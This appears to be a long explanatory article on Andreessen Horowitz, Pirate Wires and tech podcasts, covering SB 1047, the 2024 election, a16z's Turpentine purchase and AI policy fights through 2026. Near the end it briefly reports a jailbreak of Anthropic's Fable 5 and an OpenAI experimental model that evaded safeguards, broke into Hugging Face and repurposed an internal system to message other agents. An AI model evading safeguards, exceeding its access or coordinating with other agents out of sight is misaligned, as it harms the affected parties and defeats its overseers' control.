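These figures cover only the final run, without salaries or failed experiments, but they still show that neither rule directly covered ordinary startups in 2024. The companies likely to cross a threshold soon were the largest ones and a few very well-funded newcomers. TechCrunch (2024) lists Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral among a16z's investments, and companies like these had far more reason to worry about the rules than a small firm building an app.

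The firm disagreed in a letter of 2 August to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047. a16z (2024) wrote that training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million even for early-stage AI startups. Its evidence was that many startups had raised more than that from investors. But startups also spend money on staff, experiments and serving customers, and the bill also applied only if a single training run used more than 10^26 operations.

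The letter was more persuasive about the threshold's future effects. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, so a fixed threshold would soon cover more companies. From 2027, a new state agency could change the threshold without any guidelines. The firm pointed to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now apply to smartphones.

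This criticism is stronger against the executive order than against SB 1047. If chips cost $1 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $69 million. The developer would have to report it under the order, but SB 1047 would not apply. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that lawmakers added the cost test so that the bill would not cover small companies as computing became cheaper.

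a16z was on firmer ground about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. It told Wiener that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and Brookings called that a misrepresentation. Yet the wording Friedman quoted in July had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. It did require 3 × 10^25 operations, which at $2 an hour would cost about $42 million, so few startups would have reached it. Lawmakers later added a $10 million minimum, according to Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024).

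The firm also overstated the law's reach when it claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under it. Most of the duties fell on the original developer, who had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down copies it controlled, and hire an outside auditor. But the developer also had to consider what other people might do with modified copies. A company like Meta might therefore decide not to release its model's weights, the numbers that let others run and change it. That would hurt startups that depended on free models, even if they had broken no rules.

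Brookings partly conceded this, saying the bill could make open release harder if a jury decided that releasing a dangerous model was careless. It also noted that people could strip the safeguards from current open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, which shows both why a developer might reasonably fear liability and why lawmakers wanted developers to think before releasing a model.

a16z also objected that developers would have to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The firm expected lawyers to list every imaginable danger, paperwork that big companies could afford more easily than startups. Brookings replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake wouldn't count. Lawmakers removed the perjury clause anyway. They also accepted Anthropic's request that the attorney general be able to sue only when serious harm had happened or was imminent.

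Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models" and could create a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous (veto message quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). This was nearly the opposite of a16z's complaint that the bill covered too many companies. The next year, lawmakers working on a successor, SB 53, tried to protect startups in another way, with a committee amendment that limited the bill's "large developers" to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue (California Assembly, 2025).

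### Pirate Wires and Dan Hendrycks

Pirate Wires opposed SB 1047 throughout. Friedman's guide was hostile in tone, but it described the bill's thresholds accurately and linked to the text. Dean Ball went further in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, predicting "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI" and blaming the bill on effective altruists. He wrote that virtually everyone else concerned was against it, though he named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as lending credibility to the safety side.

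In its most important story on the bill, Pirate Wires (2024) reported on 19 July that Dan Hendrycks had a possible financial conflict of interest. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that sold tools for testing AI models and had launched that week. Gorrell, who wrote the story, argued that the bill could create customers for those tools.

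Hendrycks replied on X that Gray Swan had no plans to offer the audits the bill required and that he was only an adviser there. Gorrell found this unconvincing. Gray Swan's website called Hendrycks a co-founder, and even if someone else did the audits, companies might buy Gray Swan's tools to produce the data auditors needed.

Six days after the story, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. Ball later wrote in Pirate Wires that Hendrycks had acted after its coverage, which is plausible given the timing.

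The conflict of interest was worth reporting, but other parts of the story were weaker. Pirate Wires had to correct an error about who would choose the auditors and clarify the order in which Wiener had approached the center. It also said the center's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Its evidence included Labenz's interview with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the group, on The Cognitive Revolution. But Calvin had told Labenz that his side gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

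Gorrell's test also applies to the bill's opponents. In its letter to Wiener, a16z said that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, some of which might have had to obey the law. The firm had at least as much money at stake as Hendrycks did, and it kept its investments, though this doesn't make its arguments wrong.

### The campaign on Pirate Wires and Moment of Zen

Solana treated the election as part of a larger fight over culture. In a year-end review, Solana (2024) wrote that "the censors lost" and summarized one story about the stakes before November as "they literally want to jail our founders". He wrote that the attempt on Trump's life had changed the country, and that the good wishes Democrats sent afterward showed they didn't really think democracy was in danger. That inference is weak, because someone can consider a candidate dangerous and still be horrified by an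 attempt to kill him. Solana was less loyal to Trump's campaign on other subjects, calling the rumor that Haitian immigrants were eating cats "a rallying call and a smokescreen alike".

Moment of Zen covered the election through interviews. On 22 June, Torenberg talked to Hanania for over an hour about the two parties, and My Podcast Data lists a chapter called "Trump's Political Genius and Threat to Democracy". Hanania supported Trump that year but later said voting for him had been a mistake. In August, Labenz and Samuel Hammond, an economist who had made a case for Trump, discussed on the show what a Trump presidency would mean for AI. Labenz returned on 31 August with Joshua Steinman, the former Trump official. They spent about 13 minutes on Trump, his treatment by the media and why people disparaged him before they discussed arms treaties with China.

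On 7 September, the show republished an Econ 102 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which included about five minutes on SB 1047. Anthropic had told lawmakers it would support the bill if they amended it, and Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* credits the company with many of the final changes. Moment of Zen's listeners could therefore hear from someone who had negotiated over the bill, while Pirate Wires mostly argued for killing it.

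### Andreessen's account of the White House meetings

In the July episode, Andreessen said he had warned White House officials that regulating AI technology itself might mean restricting mathematics. He said an official answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any area of math it thought was "leading in a bad direction". Andreessen called this quotation "verbatim".

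After the election, Andreessen gave these meetings a larger role in his explanation for endorsing Trump. On Joe Rogan's podcast in late November, the host asked him what he did after leaving a meeting like that. Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump," in a clip quoted by Power Line (2024). In December, TechCrunch reported his claim that officials had told him, "don't fund AI startups."

This doesn't quite match what the two founders said in July. Andreessen said then that the tax proposal was what "tipped me hard", while Fortune (2024) reported from the same episode that crypto regulation had made him switch sides. All three issues may have mattered, but in July he didn't single out AI as the decisive one. Horowitz also described the officials' view of startups more mildly then, saying they believed that startups wouldn't be important and that only a few companies would be able to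 build big models. That is a prediction, though an investor could easily hear it as a warning to stay away.

Andreessen didn't identify the officials, and TechCrunch noted that nobody knew how they would remember the conversation. It added that the administration's public measures were less drastic than what he described. Those measures involved reporting large training runs, not classifying math. Still, Andreessen told the story months before Trump won, so he didn't make it up afterward to please the new administration. Horowitz was less certain about the history behind it. Asked later in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* about the classification of physics, he said, "I really don't know what they did."

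### Tech workers' votes

The best-known evidence of a swing to Trump is a list of 17 supporters that David Sacks posted the day after the episode, inviting others to join them. It included Horowitz, Andreessen, Musk, Thiel and Lonsdale. Harris also had rich supporters in technology. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, was giving $7 million to a committee backing her, and that Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, had endorsed her. In September, Parvini and O'Brien (2024) covered the investors on her side in *VCs backing Kamala Harris are 'trying to buy the right type of risk'*. By late October, Fortune reported in a headline that more billionaires were publicly backing Harris than Trump.

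None of this shows how engineers, designers or sales staff voted. Donors choose to make their politics public, and the richest of them have business interests that their employees don't share. Horowitz supported both candidates within three months, which suggests that a donation can be about friendship or access as well as political belief.

It's even harder to show that the podcasts changed anyone's vote. The July episode had 156,801 YouTube views when someone copied its page, but many of those viewers could have been journalists, existing Trump supporters or people outside the United States. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to ask the same people about their voting plans before and after they listened, and compare them with similar people who didn't listen.

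The Ben & Marc Show didn't campaign steadily either. a16z's episode list has nothing between 16 July and 22 October, when the show returned with an episode about an AI bot that had become a crypto millionaire. On election day, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) released *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, which followed a joint statement with Microsoft, one of the Big Tech companies they had contrasted with Little Tech. They released "Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups" a week later.

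## Andreessen Horowitz's purchase of Turpentine and the coverage since, 2025 and 2026

### The sale

On 21 April 2025, a16z announced that it was buying Turpentine and that Torenberg would join the firm as a general partner, one of its senior investors. Andreessen and Torenberg both signed the announcement, but it is written in Andreessen's voice. They didn't disclose a price.

Andreessen praised Turpentine's podcasts for their expertise in particular jobs and industries, and wrote that some a16z founders had given its membership network "rave reviews". He also wrote that somebody would someday tell the full story of the group chats, and credited Torenberg with having "played a valuable role in facilitating the vibe shift". People in technology use "vibe shift" to mean the turn away from progressive politics before Trump's second election.

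The sale suited Torenberg's earlier plan to gather a trusted audience through Turpentine and then sell it something more valuable than advertising, though he didn't give his own reasons in the announcement. A venture firm can offer founders in that audience funding. If one very successful founder takes a16z's money because of a podcast, the firm could earn more from that than Turpentine would from years of sponsors. Torenberg's job also grew, and a16z (2026) describes him as an investor who is also "running our marketing & ecosystem orgs".

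### Publicity for startups

*What is New Media?* (Torenberg, Danco and colleagues, 2025) presents Creative Artists Agency as the model for the firm's media work. Michael Ovitz founded the agency in 1975 to give actors and artists more power against a few dozen Hollywood companies, and a16z's New Media team would do something similar for founders. The team advertises this help on an a16z page titled *Go-Direct as a Service*.

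The team makes launch videos, edits founders' essays, publishes them on the firm's channels and plans the launch around them. a16z gives the example of World Labs, AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company. Four weeks before World Labs released a product called Marble, the team proposed filming the announcement on a stage surrounded by LED screens, with Marble generating the scenery as the cameras ran. The team also made a documentary about the filming, held an event and introduced the company to visual-effects influencers.

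In June 2026, a16z said its X account had a million followers, its daily newsletter a quarter of a million subscribers, its podcast a million downloads a month and its Instagram account 160,000 followers. These numbers come from a sales pitch to founders, and downloads count episodes rather than people. If a typical listener downloaded 20 episodes a month, a million downloads would come from 50,000 people. That audience could still be valuable if it included many founders, engineers and investors.

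The team also helps with hiring. It runs events and fellowships for people in fields such as design and marketing, partly to get to know those who might later start companies and ask a16z for money. Torenberg had hoped to use Turpentine in the same way, and he now had a large investment firm that could act on what he learned.

Despite its name for the service, the team still arranges press coverage, and it concedes in its account of the work that "the right story in the right publication can still matter a lot". Going direct has made founders less dependent on journalists, but a favorable article by someone outside the firm is still useful to them.

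### The a16z Show, Monitoring the Situation and TBPN

Torenberg became a regular host of the firm's main podcast, now called The a16z Show. In one episode about media, the speakers discuss principles including "When in doubt, flood the zone". One of them recalls in a16z's transcript that the firm used to guard most against leaks of its investment returns, after The New York Times obtained some early figures. The Ben & Marc Show also continued, and Torenberg joined the firm's two founders on it in July 2025 to discuss the collapse of trust in institutions.

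On 21 April 2026, exactly a year after the Turpentine announcement, the firm launched Monitoring the Situation, an "always-on media network on X". In a16z's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), Torenberg and Theo Jaffee talk with Andreessen about the launch and the "current thing", which is whatever everybody online is arguing about at the moment. A network like this can respond to news within minutes, which is useful for shaping an argument but leaves little time to check the first reports.

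Moment of Zen's last listed episode dates from August 2025. That year, its feed consisted mostly of conversations between Torenberg and Samo Burja, who writes about institutions and how they decay. Torenberg's new job is the most likely reason the show ended, although it had already moved away from its three original hosts.

OpenAI made a similar purchase in the spring of 2026, when it bought TBPN, a technology talk show hosted by Jordi Hays and John Coogan. OpenAI paid more than $100 million, according to *Autonomous Agents*, by Kyle Paoletta, in Columbia Journalism Review. a16z didn't publish its price for Turpentine, so outsiders can't tell which buyer valued its shows more highly. The two deals create different conflicts of interest, because a16z wants good publicity for many companies, while TBPN's hosts have to discuss their owner, its competitors and the officials who regulate it.

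Paoletta finds that TBPN's views on regulation are close to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders, and calls this "hardly surprising" given who owns the show. But OpenAI may have bought TBPN because it already liked what the hosts said. Finding out whether the sale changed anything would require comparing episodes from before and after it.

### Allies in government

Several people from this circle worked on AI policy in Trump's second administration. Sacks, whose interview Moment of Zen had republished in 2024, became the White House's "AI czar". Fortune (2025) reported that he opposed state AI laws because a "patchwork" of rules would hold back American companies in a race with other countries. He also repeatedly criticized Anthropic. When Bloomberg suggested that his attacks had led to federal scrutiny of the company, he denied it and pointed out that the White House had recently approved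 Anthropic's Claude app for government use.

Sacks also wanted to loosen controls on exporting powerful chips to China. By the time Platformer published *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he had left his job as czar for a presidential council of science advisers, and people who wanted fast AI development were losing influence in the White House.

Krishnan, who had started the "Build" chat in 2020, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Dean Ball, who had attacked SB 1047 in Pirate Wires, went to the White House to work on Trump's original AI policy. He later left and became one of the administration's sharpest critics.

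At first, the administration did what its supporters in technology had asked. In January 2025, a Pirate Wires article quoted by From the New World claimed that Biden's executive order subjected American companies to "global AI governance". Trump revoked the order that month, fulfilling a promise in the platform that Andreessen had read aloud in July 2024.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invited developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

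Ten days later, the Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called this the government's biggest step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred access by all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell users apart by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone, according to AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026).

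The government was worried about a "jailbreak" of Fable 5 that Amazon researchers had reported. A jailbreak is a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. By 1 July, MLex (2026) had reported that the government had lifted the controls, though it had cleared Mythos 5 only for American organizations.

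The White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. According to CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026), a CNN report, OpenAI agreed to limit the initial release to government-approved partners. Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI publicly confirmed the arrangement but objected to making it permanent.

| Measure | Date | What the government wanted | Binding? |
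|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Reports on very large training runs | Yes |
| Trump's executive order | 2 June 2026 | A look at advanced models before release | No |
| Directive to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | No foreign nationals using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes |
| Request to OpenAI | Late June 2026 | GPT-5.6 for approved partners only | No, but OpenAI complied |

People on opposite sides of the AI debate criticized how the government had acted. Brad Carson, who heads a political committee that favors AI safety rules, told CNN that the government could properly recall a dangerous model, but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who usually opposes AI regulation, called the directive "truly outrageous" and warned people not to judge it by whether they liked Anthropic.

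The directive also hurt a cause Andreessen cared about. He had argued in 2023 that America had to spread its AI around the world before China did. After the directive, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the two models as an example of the danger of relying too heavily on a single supplier.

### Masnick's charge and the best answer to it

Andreessen defended the directive, according to AFP, which counted him and Sacks among the Trump supporters who had strongly opposed AI regulation until a few weeks earlier. But Coinlive describes a long satirical post on X in which he mocked both sides of the argument over regulation without choosing between them. Ball asked him to say plainly whether he supported export controls on AI models. Unsatisfied with the response, Ball wrote that Andreessen thought such controls were "based", internet slang for admirable, as long as they hit people he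 hated or companies he had failed to invest in early. That is an opponent's summary, and the part about motives is a guess.

Masnick had already complained, in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, that Trump was rebuilding Biden's voluntary testing program in a worse form. On 29 June he went further in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Andreessen and Horowitz had said they backed Trump partly because Biden would hold back powerful AI models. Trump had now restricted such models more severely than Biden had. Masnick found no sign that the pair regretted their choice and wrote that there had been "crickets" from them. Andreessen had in fact commented, though Masnick could fairly complain that he hadn't admitted a mistake.

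To explain their motives, Masnick quoted Jason Calacanis, an investor and a host of All-In. Tim Miller of The Bulwark, a publication critical of Trump, had asked Calacanis why investors were so angry with Biden. "Because Biden didn't return their calls," he replied. Calacanis said he was explaining how business people thought, not giving his own view, and he doesn't speak for a16z, so his answer is only weak evidence about Andreessen and Horowitz.

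The best answer to Masnick starts from Horowitz's statement in July 2024 that "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." Sacks described the directive as such a case in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter, thezvi. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards, which could expose the cyberattack abilities of the more powerful Mythos. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when it refused. He said they would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem. Krishnan also pointed people to this explanation. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, so Sacks was right that they could be temporary.

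The details weaken this defense. Mowshowitz replied that no usable language model can resist every attack, so it mattered a great deal whether officials wanted Anthropic to fix one weakness or promise that nobody would ever find another. Sacks didn't make clear which. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, singling out Fable made little sense. Horowitz's principle fits the OpenAI case even less well, because the White House restricted GPT-5.6 before its public release. His complaint about outlawing cars in advance applies better to Trump's officials, who were keeping new models away from most of the public, than to Biden's order, which only required reports.

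A supporter of Trump could also answer that AI was never the only issue. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained just as strongly about crypto and taxes in 2024, so they could dislike what happened in June and still think they had made the right choice. That is a reasonable explanation for why they didn't regret their endorsement, but it doesn't justify defending the directive, so the criticism applies more to Andreessen than to Horowitz. Thierer's response shows that someone with similar views on regulation could oppose the directive even though Anthropic was its target.

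The rules didn't become much clearer over the summer. According to Techdirt, the White House didn't plan to publish its new framework for evaluating advanced models. Unpublished rules may be worse for startups than burdensome ones, since lawyers can't tell them how to comply.

### AI safety on the shows in 2026

In April, Solana devoted a Pirate Wires episode to violence against technology leaders, with the forecaster Nate Silver as his guest. The episode concerned a different kind of safety, the danger that anger about AI might pose to the people building it. That danger can be real whether or not the fears behind the anger are justified.

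The a16z Show gave AI safety more attention than its owners' views might suggest. Two recent episodes state a position in their titles: "The Case Against an AI Pause", with Eddy Lazzarin, and "AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate", with Steven Sinofsky. But Jaffee and his co-host Sofia Puccini also interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an episode titled "How Should We Navigate Superintelligence?" Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to make people take the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

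In July, OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Politicians from both parties called for investigations or legal action. Paoletta reports that technology podcasts tended to treat the break-in as an engineering puzzle or a business opportunity. On TBPN, which OpenAI owned, Hays argued that public fear also gives companies a chance to sell remedies. He may well be right that security companies will find customers, but this doesn't address whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

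Dwarkesh Patel, an independent podcaster with more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, focused on how the attack worked. The agent had turned an internal system into a message board to communicate with other agents, and Patel compared this to Philip II of Macedon building the army that Alexander the Great would lead. Since Patel is independent, ownership by an AI company can't fully explain this kind of coverage, and some hosts may produce it because the technology fascinates them.

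All-In was more hostile to warnings about AI. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it might wipe out humanity before the decade ended. All-In responded three days later with an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" Sacks asked what new evidence Coxon had offered and called his warning "all just vibes". Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Coxon was part of an effort to sink the AI industry, and Calacanis wondered whether he was a "rogue agent". Sacks concluded that the groups behind such warnings wanted a federal department of AI.

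Sacks's question about evidence was fair, and Andreessen had asked a similar one in 2023. But Coxon was describing what AI developers believed, which he was well placed to know from working at Anthropic, even if his colleagues were wrong about the danger. The theory of a coordinated plot needed evidence too. Sacks's position was also awkward because he had defended an unprecedented federal restriction on an AI model only three months earlier.

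The public was more worried than the hosts. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 86 percent of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Because the question included that tradeoff, the result is more informative than one from a question about whether safety is good. But it didn't commit respondents to a particular law, and many people who like the idea of standards might object to the ones Congress wrote.

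### Owners who invest in their subjects

Critics of these shows say their owners can make money from what the hosts tell listeners. a16z has committed billions of dollars to AI startups and has a strong interest in government policy toward them. In one episode, Andreessen discusses crypto regulation with Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto funds. Horowitz had described a16z in 2024 as the largest crypto investor in the world. In another episode, Torenberg interviews Masad, whose company Replit has received investment from both Torenberg and a16z.

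Defenders usually say that nobody is hiding this, since the firm's name is in the title of The a16z Show, and that people who invest in AI for a living often know more about it than a general reporter. The New Media team quotes an essay that calls this "insider media" and says of its supposed echo chamber that "the proximity is very much the product". The defense is fairly strong on technical subjects, because a founder who has spent years training models can explain problems that an outsider might not know to ask about.

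It is weaker on regulation, where much of the disagreement is about who should bear a risk. Investors are experts on what a rule would cost their companies, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept. A listener who knows who owns a show also may not know what the hosts chose to leave out. Andreessen and Horowitz's crypto investments were well known when they attacked crypto regulation in July 2024, but listeners had to go elsewhere to hear about the fraud at FTX.

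The problem is harder to dismiss because Torenberg interviews founders while running the firm's marketing. The New Media team describes its test for taking on work as "If it's helpful for founders, we're going to do it". That rule is sensible for a publicity department, but a journalist would sometimes have to publish things that help the audience and hurt the founder.

Paoletta has his own interest in criticizing these shows, since he writes for a magazine about journalism and they compete with journalists for attention. An investor's funding also doesn't always determine what goes on air. Labenz brought safety advocates onto The Cognitive Revolution while it belonged to Torenberg's network, and The a16z Show invited Bostrom.

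Andreessen Horowitz doesn't fully disclose its investments, either. Beneath its posts, the firm links to a list of them so that readers can look for conflicts, but according to the small print, the list omits companies that haven't given the firm permission to disclose its investment. A listener who doesn't find a guest's company on the list therefore can't be sure that a16z has no stake in it.
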